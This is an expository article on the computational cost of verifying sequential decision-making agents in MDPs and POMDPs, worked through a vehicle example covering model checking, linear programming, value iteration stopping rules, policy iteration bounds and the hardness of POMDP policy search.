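# Computational limits on verifying sequential decision-making agents in MDPs and POMDPs

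## What does it mean to verify an agent that acts under uncertainty?

In computer science, to verify a system is to prove mathematically that it has a stated property. Testing provides weaker evidence because it covers only the runs someone tried. For systems that make a sequence of decisions in a partly random environment, the property usually includes a probability. For example, an engineer may want to verify that a warehouse robot reaches its charging station with probability at least 0.95. Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities algorithmically from a model of the system. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the technique to the 1980s, when researchers found it difficult to prove randomised algorithms correct, especially for programs that run in parallel. Engineers have since applied it to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers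 and robots. Models of the Bluetooth protocol had more than $10^{10}$ states.

Some of these computations take little time, while others grow so fast with the size of the model that no computer could finish them for large models. A few questions sound ordinary, but provably no algorithm can answer them. Which case applies depends on what the agent observes, whether its behaviour is already fixed, and what counts as success.

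### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state $v$ and action $a$, a probability $P(v' \mid v, a)$ of moving to each state $v'$. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A small example is enough for most purposes. A vehicle at Start has to reach Goal without ending in Crash. Once it reaches Goal or Crash, it stays there. At Start it can choose "fast" or "slow". Either action may leave it at Start, in which case it chooses again.

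| Action | To Goal | To Crash | Back to Start | Ever reaches Goal, if always chosen | Ever reaches Crash, if always chosen | Expected number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 1.18 |
| slow | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1.96 |

A policy, which some authors call a strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks the next action, or a probability distribution over actions, from what the agent has seen so far. "Always fast" and "slow on the first three moves, then toss a coin" are both policies. Fixing a policy leaves a purely random process, called the induced Markov chain.

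The last three columns of the table come from these chains. Let $x$ be the probability that "always fast" ever reaches Goal from Start. The vehicle reaches Goal on its first move with probability 0.8. With probability 0.15 it returns to Start, where its probability of reaching Goal is again $x$. So $x = 0.8 + 0.15x$, which gives $x = 0.8/0.85 \approx 0.941$. The same reasoning for "always slow" gives $0.5/0.51 \approx 0.980$. If the requirement is a probability above 0.95, "always slow" passes and "always fast" fails, even though a single fast move is much more likely to reach Goal than a single slow one. The long-run probability depends on how the moves that leave Start divide between Goal and Crash, a ratio of 16 to 1 for fast moves and 50 to 1 for slow moves.

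Policies that mix the two actions lie in between. Tossing a fair coin before every move yields $0.65/0.68 \approx 0.956$, which also passes. The vehicle can choose "fast" up to about 67 per cent of the time and still pass. No policy does better than 0.980.

### When the agent cannot see the state

In practice, sensors are noisy and some facts stay hidden. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, actions and observations and a transition function $\mathbf{T}$, where $\mathbf{T}(o, q \mid q', a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $q'$ leads to state $q$ and produces observation $o$. An MDP is the special case in which the observation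 always identifies the state. A policy for a POMDP may use only the sequence of past actions and observations.

From that sequence the agent can work out how likely each state is. The resulting distribution over states is its belief, written $\mathbf{b}$, and the states to which the belief gives positive probability form the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $q$ is

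$$\mathbf{b}_{a,o}(q) = \frac{\sum_{q'} \mathbf{b}(q')\,\mathbf{T}(o, q \mid q', a)}{\sum_{q''}\sum_{q'} \mathbf{b}(q')\,\mathbf{T}(o, q'' \mid q', a)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator adds up the probabilities of arriving in $q$ and receiving $o$ from each previous state, weighted by the old belief in that state. The denominator is the total probability of receiving $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

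Suppose the vehicle's brakes are either sound or worn, their condition never changes, and the agent cannot inspect them. With sound brakes, "fast" has the probabilities given above. With worn brakes, it leads to Goal with probability 0.5, to Crash with 0.2 and back to Start with 0.3. The agent initially considers both conditions equally likely, drives fast, and returns to Start. The weight for sound brakes is $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ and for worn brakes $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, so the new belief is one third sound and two thirds worn. A second return makes it one fifth sound and four fifths worn, and after $n$ returns the odds are $2^n$ to 1 in favour of worn brakes. The belief support stays the same throughout, since both conditions remain possible.

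Only two hidden conditions produced infinitely many beliefs in this example, and this is the main technical difficulty with POMDPs. The current belief contains everything in the history that bears on the future, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This belief MDP is fully observable because the agent always knows its current belief. But it generally has infinitely many states, so algorithms that go through the states of a finite MDP can't be applied to it directly.

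### Three tasks that go by the name of verification

When the policy is given, verification means forming the Markov chain it induces and computing the probability in question, as for "always fast" above. Partial observation doesn't always complicate this. With the uncertain brakes, "always fast" reaches Goal with probability 0.941 if the brakes are sound and $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.714$ if they are worn, which averages to about 0.828 if the two conditions are equally likely. The calculation doesn't require a belief because the policy ignores its observations.

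The threshold problem is whether any policy achieves a probability or reward above a given number. The policy is no longer part of the input, so the algorithm has to reason about infinitely many policies. In robotics this is often the more useful task, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a shift there from checking fixed systems towards generating controllers that are correct by construction. The threshold problem is also useful to an inspector who knows the vehicle's possible actions but not its policy. The inspector can ask whether any policy crashes with probability above 0.06. None does, because the worst policy, "always fast", crashes with probability 0.059, so the limit holds whichever policy the vehicle uses. Security analysts use MDPs in much the same way, with actions representing an attacker's possible moves.

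Another task is to bound the reachability value, which is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target. Strictly, this value is a supremum, because in some models policies can get arbitrarily close to it but none attains it. An algorithm may return an interval that is certain to contain the value, or a number within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of it. Lower bounds are easier to find than upper bounds, because any policy we can evaluate provides a lower bound, while an upper bound needs an argument that covers all policies. How tight the interval must be depends on its purpose. An interval from 0.97 to 0.99 is enough to decide whether the value exceeds the threshold of 0.95, but an interval from 0.94 to 0.99 is not.

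These tasks differ greatly in computational difficulty. Fijalkow and colleagues recount that an algorithm can compute the reachability value of an MDP in polynomial time, but that for POMDPs in general, no algorithm can decide whether the reachability value meets a given threshold, or even approximate the value.

### Which properties, and how precisely

Reachability concerns whether the agent ever enters a set of target states, and safety concerns whether it always stays out of a set of bad states. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe is 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state, so for MDPs the two calculations look the same. In the vehicle example, every run ends in Goal or Crash with probability 1, so the probability of avoiding Crash equals the probability of reaching Goal. This would no longer hold if the vehicle had a third action, "wait", that always led back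 to Start, because a vehicle that waited forever would be safe but never arrive. An agent that does nothing useful can therefore satisfy a guarantee of safety alone, which is why specifications normally also require some form of progress.

Reward properties assign a number to each step and concern the total, usually its expected value. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed. If each move takes one unit of time, "always fast" needs $1/0.85 \approx 1.18$ moves on average before the run ends and "always slow" needs $1/0.51 \approx 1.96$, so "always fast" meets a limit of 1.5 expected moves and "always slow" does not, the reverse of the result under the 0.95 threshold. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give examples from computer networks, including a requirement that the mean time to failure be at least 200 hours. Rewards may also shrink with time, which changes what an algorithm can compute.

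Each of these properties raises both qualitative and quantitative questions. A question is qualitative if it concerns whether a probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and quantitative if it concerns any value in between. In a finite MDP, the answers to qualitative questions about reachability and safety depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. No policy in the example reaches Goal with probability 1, because both actions carry some risk of Crash, and this would still hold if the risk of a slow move were one in a billion. If that risk were exactly zero, "always slow" would succeed with probability 1. The agent could still return to Start forever in principle, but the chance that it is still there after $n$ moves is $0.49^n$, which tends to 0. Qualitative answers are therefore robust when an engineer has only estimated the probabilities, provided the engineer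 is right about which events are impossible. They are also coarse, because a risk of one in a billion and a risk of one in two both count as positive.

### Undecidable problems and expensive ones

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs, for instance whether some policy exceeds a given threshold in a given POMDP. An algorithm decides the problem if, on every input, it stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. The problem is undecidable if no algorithm does this. The classic example, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936, is whether a given computer program ever halts. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every input, even with faster hardware or better programming. People can still solve particular POMDPs, sometimes by hand.

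Decidable problems differ in cost, and complexity theory sorts them into classes according to how the cost grows with the length $n$ of the input, which for an MDP means the written list of its states, actions and probabilities. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, that is, within a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of $n$. In NP are the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), with the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another: nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is much faster than trying all groups of that size, but anyone who has the 300 names need only look up 44,850 pairs. PSPACE contains what an algorithm can solve with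 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME allows time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$, and 2EXPTIME allows $2^{2^{p(n)}}$. Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXPTIME} \subseteq \mathrm{2EXPTIME}.$$

PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many configurations before it repeats one. For $n = 10$, the exponential $2^n$ is 1,024, and the double exponential $2^{2^n}$ has 309 digits.

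A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. The strength of a hardness result depends on the class. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, proves that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME and EXPTIME strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME. An EXPTIME-hard problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this limit is as unconditional as undecidability. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and PSPACE-hardness only if P ≠ PSPACE. The second assumption is safer because it follows from the first.

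Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. On 4 November 2026, Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) listed the question among those that AI had not solved. On 3 December, Fortnow still treated it as open but firmly held that the two classes differ. If P and NP were proved equal, NP-hardness results about agents would no longer be evidence of intractability, but undecidability and EXPTIME-hardness results would be unaffected. Even then, the practical effect might be small because, as Fortnow notes, the algorithm could be too slow ever to use. If P ≠ NP, programs could still do well on the inputs people care about, because hardness concerns the worst inputs of each size.

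Some authors have obtained sharper lower bounds from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026, OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), refuted the hypothesis. Lower bounds that assumed it therefore no longer stand, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of them, with slightly smaller exponents, from a weaker assumption that dates from 1990.

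The new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that he lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 per cent in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

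## How costly is model checking when the agent sees the full state?

The standard way to compute the reachability value of an MDP in polynomial time is linear programming, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

### Reachability as a linear program

Let $x_v$ be the reachability value when the agent starts in state $v$. Target states have $x_v = 1$. States with no path to the target have $x_v = 0$, and a graph search finds them. The remaining values solve the linear program

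$$\text{minimise } \sum_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_v \ge \sum_{v'} P(v' \mid v, a)\, x_{v'} \ \text{ for every such state } v \text{ and action } a.$$

Each inequality means that the best policy from $v$ does at least as well as taking action $a$ once and then continuing optimally. Setting every value to 1 satisfies all the inequalities, so the program must find the smallest solution.

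For the vehicle, with Goal as the target, only Start has an unknown value:

$$\text{minimise } x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 0.80 + 0.15x, \qquad x \ge 0.50 + 0.49x.$$

The inequality for "fast" amounts to $x \ge 0.941$ and the one for "slow" to $x \ge 0.980$, so the minimum is 0.980, or exactly 50/51. At this value the inequality for "slow" holds with equality, which identifies "slow" as the best action. (One can't always read off the policy this way. The earlier "wait" action would contribute $x \ge x$, which also holds with equality, although it never leads to Goal.)

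For reachability in a finite MDP, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. With 100 states and 10 actions in each, there are $10^{100}$ such policies, but the problem can be solved with a linear program of at most 100 variables and 1,000 inequalities. Parallel computers probably can't speed this up dramatically in the worst case, because solving MDPs is P-complete, and so as hard to parallelise as linear programming, according to the 1995 paper *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*.

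### End components and runs without end

Some requirements concern runs that never stop, for example that a delivery vehicle keeps making deliveries. To check them, an algorithm looks for end components. An end component is a set of states with at least one action chosen for each. These actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. In the original example, Goal and Crash are each an end component on their own. Start is not, because both of its actions may leave it, but it would be one if the vehicle could also wait there.

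Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. This is because an agent that takes an action infinitely often will almost surely experience each of its possible outcomes infinitely often, so every outcome leads to a state in the set. A question about infinite behaviour therefore splits into two easier ones: which end components satisfy the requirement, and how likely the agent is to reach one that does.

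Suppose the vehicle unloads at Goal and then returns to Start for another trip. Every move from Start risks a crash, so Crash is now the only end component. Under any policy, the vehicle eventually crashes with probability 1, so it makes infinitely many deliveries with probability 0. A vehicle that always drives slowly still makes 50 deliveries on average before the crash. If slow moves carried no risk, Start and Goal would together form an end component and the vehicle could deliver forever.

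An MDP can have exponentially many end components, but the maximal ones never overlap, so there are no more of them than there are states. An algorithm finds the maximal ones in polynomial time by splitting the graph into strongly connected parts, deleting the actions that may leave their part, and repeating until nothing changes.

### Checking PCTL and LTL formulas

Engineers usually write requirements in a temporal logic. PCTL attaches probability bounds to states and allows one bound inside another. An example is

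$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathrm{F}\ \mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\ \textit{Crash}]\big],$$

where F means "eventually". In words, the vehicle reaches, with probability at least 0.9, a state from which the risk of a crash is at most 1 per cent. On an MDP, each bound has to hold for all policies, at least under the usual reading.

The model checker starts with the innermost part of the formula. The highest probability of ever crashing is 0 from Goal, 0.059 from Start and 1 from Crash, so only Goal satisfies the inner bound. The checker then computes the lowest probability of reaching Goal from Start, which is 0.941, under "always fast". This exceeds the outer bound of 0.9, so the formula holds at Start. Each operator takes a graph search and at most one linear program, except that an operator with a deadline takes one pass over the model per step. The total time is polynomial in the size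 of the model and linear in the number of operators. PCTL checking is this fast because each operator considers all policies afresh. Finding a single policy that satisfies a whole formula is harder.

An LTL formula describes single runs, and the task is to compute the highest probability that a run satisfies it. For example, G F *Goal* ("always eventually Goal") holds on the runs that visit Goal infinitely often. The algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that reads the run one state at a time and tracks whatever matters to the formula. A common type, the Rabin automaton, has a list of pairs $(B_i, G_i)$ of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if, for some $i$, it enters $B_i$ only finitely often and $G_i$ infinitely often. The algorithm then builds the product, an MDP whose states are pairs of a model state and an automaton state, and searches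 it for accepting end components, where the agent can stay forever and meet the acceptance condition. The linear program above computes the highest probability of reaching one of these components, which equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The automaton also serves as memory for the policy. Suppose the vehicle has to reach Goal within three moves. The automaton counts the moves, and the product has a separate copy of Start for each number of moves left.

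| Moves left | Value if "fast" comes next | Value if "slow" comes next | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | fast |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.892 | fast |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.951 | slow |

The best policy drives slowly once and then fast, and succeeds with probability 0.951. Always driving fast succeeds with probability 0.938 and always driving slowly with probability 0.865, so a policy can meet a requirement of 0.95 only by varying its actions.

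The translation takes the most computation, because the deterministic automaton for a formula of length $n$ may need a number of states that is doubly exponential in $n$. One exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess how the run will continue, and the other from removing the guesses. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in 1995 that deciding whether some policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability above a threshold is 2EXPTIME-complete for MDPs, so no method can avoid doubly exponential time in general. They also showed that the corresponding problem for Markov chains is PSPACE-complete. Algorithms for chains can work with the nondeterministic automaton and avoid the second exponential. This generally fails in an MDP, because the automaton would have to guess the future before chance and the agent's later choices had determined it.

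In both cases, the hardness comes from the formula alone. For any fixed formula, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) reports the same pattern for the richer property language of the model checker PRISM, where the time is doubly exponential in the formula and polynomial in the MDP. This usually helps, because a requirement may take up one line and the model millions of states. But formulas grow when engineers combine requirements. For "visit each of these $n$ rooms at some point", the automaton needs a separate state for each set of rooms the robot may have already visited, which makes $2^n$ states.

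### When value iteration stops too early

Linear programming takes polynomial time, but *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes it as quite slow in practice and unsuited to larger MDPs. When *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) appeared, two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, used value iteration by default. Value iteration starts with the value 0 for every state outside the target and repeatedly replaces each value with the best that one action can achieve given the current values. For the vehicle and Goal, this gives 0, 0.8, 0.92, 0.951, 0.966 and so on. The $k$-th number is the highest probability of reaching Goal within $k$ moves, so the sequence begins with the values in the table above. These lower bounds approach 0.980 but never reach it, so the program needs a rule for stopping.

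The usual rule is to stop when two successive values differ by less than a small number such as $10^{-6}$. This rule can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the vehicle may also idle at Start, and that each idle step ends in Crash with probability $10^{-7}$ and otherwise leaves the vehicle there. An inspector wants to know whether the probability of a crash stays below 0.06 under every policy. It doesn't, because a vehicle that idles forever crashes with probability 1. Value iteration first computes 0.05, 0.0575 and 0.0586 from the "fast" action. On the seventh step the value changes by less than $10^{-6}$, so the program stops and reports 0.0588, and the inspector approves the vehicle. A rule based on relative instead of absolute change would stop later, at about 0.09, which is also far from 1.

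These errors are dangerous in safety work because, when value iteration starts from 0, they always understate the highest probability of an accident. How often they occur is less clear. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the ordinary stopping rule achieved the specified accuracy on most case studies, while *Sound Value Iteration* points to practical benchmarks on which it failed. A user can't tell from the output alone whether a result meets the specified accuracy.

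Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second sequence that starts from 1 and approaches the value from above. The program stops only when the two sequences are close. In the idling example, the interval still runs from 0.0588 to 1 after seven steps, so the program continues. After roughly 12,500 further steps, the lower bound passes 0.06, which proves that the vehicle violates the requirement.

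However, the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. If idling carried no risk, it would preserve whatever value Start already had, so the upper bound would stay at 1 even though the true value would be 0.059. *Optimistic Value Iteration* notes that interval iteration therefore needs an MDP in which the update has a single fixed point. For reachability, an algorithm can ensure this by merging each maximal end component into one state and dropping the actions that stay inside it. In this example, it would delete the idle action.

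*Sound Value Iteration* obtains the upper bound differently, from the probability that a run is still undecided after $k$ steps. After three fast moves, the vehicle has reached Goal with probability 0.938 and is still at Start with probability $0.15^3 \approx 0.0034$. Only the undecided runs can still reach Goal, so "always fast" reaches it with probability at most 0.9414. The method tightens this bound and extends it from a single policy to the whole MDP.

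Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until the usual rule would stop, adds a small margin to the result to form a guess, and applies one more update to that guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. This works because the update preserves order, meaning that larger inputs never produce smaller outputs. The sequence that starts from 0 therefore never exceeds the sequence that starts from the guess, which in turn never exceeds the guess. For reaching Goal, a guess of 0.9813 becomes 0.9808 after one update, so the value is at most 0.9813. For crashing with the idle action, a guess of 0.0598 rises slightly, so the algorithm rejects it and continues. *Optimistic Value Iteration* acknowledges that in difficult cases the method may need many attempts and run more slowly than its competitors. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value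 Iteration* (2023) extends the idea to models of recursive programs, using guesses that account for how fast the error shrinks in each direction. A successful guess can also serve as a certificate, because checking it takes only one update.

### How many iterations the algorithms need

Sound stopping rules make the answer reliable but not fast to compute. With the idle action, the lower sequence takes nearly 140 million steps to come within $10^{-6}$ of 1. For a model with a billion transitions, a computer that processes a billion transitions per second would take more than four years. Each extra zero after the decimal point in the idling risk adds one digit to the input and multiplies the number of steps by ten, so the running time is exponential in the length of the input.

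The same difficulty arises with discounted rewards, where the weight of a reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* gives a worst case in which value iteration takes a number of iterations proportional to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies this expression by 200.

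Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, computes the exact value of the current policy, switches to a better action in every state that has one, and repeats until no switch helps. For the vehicle, "always fast" has value 0.941. Driving slowly once and then fast would achieve $0.5 + 0.49 \times 0.941 \approx 0.961$, so the algorithm switches to "always slow", with value 0.980. A single fast move would now lower the value to 0.947, so the algorithm stops. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* observes that policy iteration tends to need far fewer iterations than value iteration, although each one takes more computation.

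For a long time it seemed possible that policy iteration was always fast. In 2010, however, John Fearnley constructed a family of MDPs on which Howard's algorithm takes exponentially many iterations. The discount factor makes a difference here too. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) recounts a proof by Yinyu Ye that, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, policy iteration stops after a number of iterations of order

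$$\frac{S^2 A}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{S}{1-\gamma}.$$

For any fixed $\gamma$, this is polynomial in $S$ and $A$. If $\gamma$ is part of the input and can be extremely close to 1, the exponential lower bound still applies.

Howard's algorithm is poorly understood even without randomness. In deterministic MDPs, where each action has one certain outcome and the aim is to maximise the long-run average reward, the best upper bound that depends only on the size of the input is still exponential. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) constructs graphs with $2n$ vertices and $(3n^2+n)/2$ edges on which the algorithm takes $(n^2+7n-6)/2$ iterations. For $n = 100$, that is 5,347 iterations on 200 vertices and 15,050 edges. The graphs contain $n$ loops, each slightly more rewarding than the one before, and a chain of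 detours that bring a one-off gain. The algorithm lengthens its detour by one vertex at a time and finds the next loop only when the detour offers no further improvement. Then it discards the detour and starts again. This roughly linear lower bound is still far below the exponential upper bound. The example is also consistent with Thomas Dueholm Hansen's conjecture that the number of iterations never exceeds the number of edges. These deterministic problems can be solved in polynomial time without Howard's algorithm, using a method Richard Karp published in 1978 whose running time is proportional to the number of edges times the number of vertices.

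### Strongly polynomial linear programming

Until November 2026, every known polynomial-time algorithm for general linear programs was only weakly polynomial. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains the term using the ellipsoid method, the earliest of these algorithms. When the input numbers have more digits, the method performs more operations and handles longer numbers. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether such an algorithm exists for linear programs was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems for the twenty-first century.

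OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 with a paper that gives a strongly polynomial algorithm. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) counts the paper among the major advances in linear programming. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm is deterministic and that the proof assistant Lean has checked the key claims.

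The 1995 paper noted that no strongly polynomial algorithm was known for MDPs, and Ye's result later provided one only for fixed discount factors. Reachability, discounted reward and long-run average reward all have linear programs whose size is polynomial in the number of states and actions, so the new algorithm solves all three in strongly polynomial time, however close the discount factor is to 1. In the idling example, lowering the risk from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-70}$ would multiply the steps of value iteration by $10^{63}$ but would not raise the bound on the new algorithm's arithmetic operations.

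The new theorem will probably have little practical effect for now. These problems were already known to be in P. Tools avoid linear programming because their models have too many states, and the theorem doesn't change that. A polynomial bound also doesn't imply that the algorithm is faster than existing solvers on any particular model.

On the same day OpenAI also refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, another standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional solid, and the refutation shows that in some solids even the shortest path between two corners is longer than any polynomial bound allows. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, since real implementations don't follow the idealised method. The refutation doesn't affect discounted MDPs. In the usual linear program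 over how often the agent takes each action, the corners correspond to policies that fix one action per state, and each edge changes the action in one state, so any two corners are at most as many edges apart as there are states. Howard's algorithm takes exponentially many steps on Fearnley's examples because of how it chooses its switches, even though a short route to the best policy exists.

### State explosion

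The polynomial bounds above are all polynomial in the number of states in the MDP, but people rarely write an MDP down state by state. They write a short program with variables, and $n$ binary variables give up to $2^n$ states, so 30 variables can give more than a billion.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this growth with a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The paper describes the game in Python, and the software generates every reachable state. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and the raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500 states, though only the parameters in the description change. Storm then simplifies the model, solves the equations for the chosen property and, on request, extracts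 an optimal policy.

The complexity rises exponentially for MDPs given as compact descriptions of this kind. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with sufficient probability is then EXPTIME-complete. The problem is in EXPTIME because an algorithm can write out the exponentially many states and solve the linear program. It is EXPTIME-hard because any exponential-time computation can be encoded as a game against chance, which the agent wins with probability 1 only if it has a good reply to every random outcome. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for compactly described MDPs, and strongly polynomial linear programming does not change this.

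Model checkers can handle large models when these have a regular structure. Symbolic methods store the transitions as decision diagrams, which share repeated parts instead of listing every state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues credit symbolic methods with much of the success of model checking on randomised distributed algorithms and communication protocols, including Bluetooth models with more than $10^{10}$ states, though these were Markov chains rather than MDPs. Storing one eight-byte value for each of $10^{10}$ states in an ordinary list would take 80 gigabytes, not counting the transitions. When the structure is irregular, the diagrams can grow as large as the list they replace.

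Statistical model checking is another option for Markov chains. It simulates many runs and estimates the probability with a statistical guarantee. It needs no list of states and works best over a limited number of steps. For an MDP, one must first choose a policy to simulate, and the estimate covers only that policy.

Model checking also checks each size of a system separately. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting configurations make a self-stabilising network algorithm slowest to recover from errors. Probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture on the networks they tried, but a proof for networks of every size came more than ten years later.

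## Is checking a given policy easier than deciding whether a safe one exists?

Under full observation, checking whether a given policy meets a reachability requirement takes polynomial time, and so does deciding whether such a policy exists. Under partial observation, checking a given policy still takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-hard for most classes of policies and undecidable for policies with unlimited memory.

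### Checking a finite-state controller

A finite-state controller is a policy whose only memory is its current node, one of a finite set. At node $k$, it draws an action from the distribution $\pi(a \mid k)$, and after observing $o$ it moves to node $\eta(k,o)$. The vehicle with the uncertain brakes could use two nodes. It drives fast in the first node. If it then observes that it is still at Start, it moves to the second node and drives slowly from then on.

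To check a controller, an algorithm tracks pairs of a POMDP state $q$ and a node $k$. Let $x_{q,k}$ be the probability of reaching the target from such a pair. It is 1 if $q$ is a target state and 0 if no path leads from the pair to the target. All other values satisfy

$$x_{q,k} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid k) \sum_{o,q'} \mathbf{T}(o, q' \mid q, a)\, x_{q',\eta(k,o)}.$$

The controller's probabilities are known, so these equations are linear. A POMDP with $n$ states and a controller with $m$ nodes give at most $nm$ unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves for them in about $(nm)^3$ operations.

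Suppose a slow move with worn brakes leads to Goal with probability 0.45, to Crash with probability 0.05 and back to Start with probability 0.50. In the second node, the vehicle reaches Goal with probability 0.980 if the brakes are sound and 0.9 if they are worn. In the first node, the values are $0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.980 \approx 0.947$ for sound brakes and $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.77$ for worn brakes. The average is 0.859, compared with 0.828 for "always fast".

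Partial observation does not make checking a given controller harder, because it restricts only what the agent sees. The verifier works from the model, which lists every state, so it never needs to compute a belief. Observations matter only because they determine the controller's next node. The product of the POMDP and the controller is an ordinary Markov chain, so the methods for checking PCTL and LTL on chains also apply to it.

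### Searching for a policy

The cost of the search depends on which policies count.

| Policies allowed in a POMDP | Deciding whether one of them meets a threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action at every step | polynomial time |
| Deterministic, using only the latest observation | NP-complete |
| Deterministic controllers of limited size | NP-complete |
| Randomised, with the same distribution at every step | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
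| Randomised, using only the latest observation | ETR-complete (between NP and PSPACE) |
| Any policy, for a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the agent observes nothing |
| Any policy, with no limit on steps | undecidable |

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) review most of these classes in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*. They point out that the search for a deterministic controller of limited size is in NP because the controller is a short, easily checked proof of a yes-answer.

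To show that the search is hard, we can turn a 3-SAT formula into a POMDP. The formula is a list of clauses like "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the POMDP starts by drawing one clause at random, and the agent never learns which. It then goes through the variables in order, and the agent observes each variable and answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the drawn clause true, the run moves to Goal. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable or, after the last one, to Fail. The model has $nm + 2$ states, so a program can write it down in polynomial time.

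A deterministic policy that uses only the latest observation gives one answer per variable, so it is an assignment. Its probability of reaching Goal is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Take the clauses "$x$ or $y$", "not $x$ or $y$" and "$x$ or not $y$", which have two literals each instead of three to keep the example short. Answering true for $x$ and false for $y$ satisfies two of the three, so the agent succeeds with probability 2/3. Answering true for both satisfies all three. In general, some policy reaches Goal with probability 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast algorithm for finding policies would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Random answers don't help, because the agent meets each variable only once and its success probability is therefore an average over assignments, which can't exceed the best assignment's. If the agent could see the drawn clause,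 the problem would be trivial, because it could choose answers that satisfy that clause.

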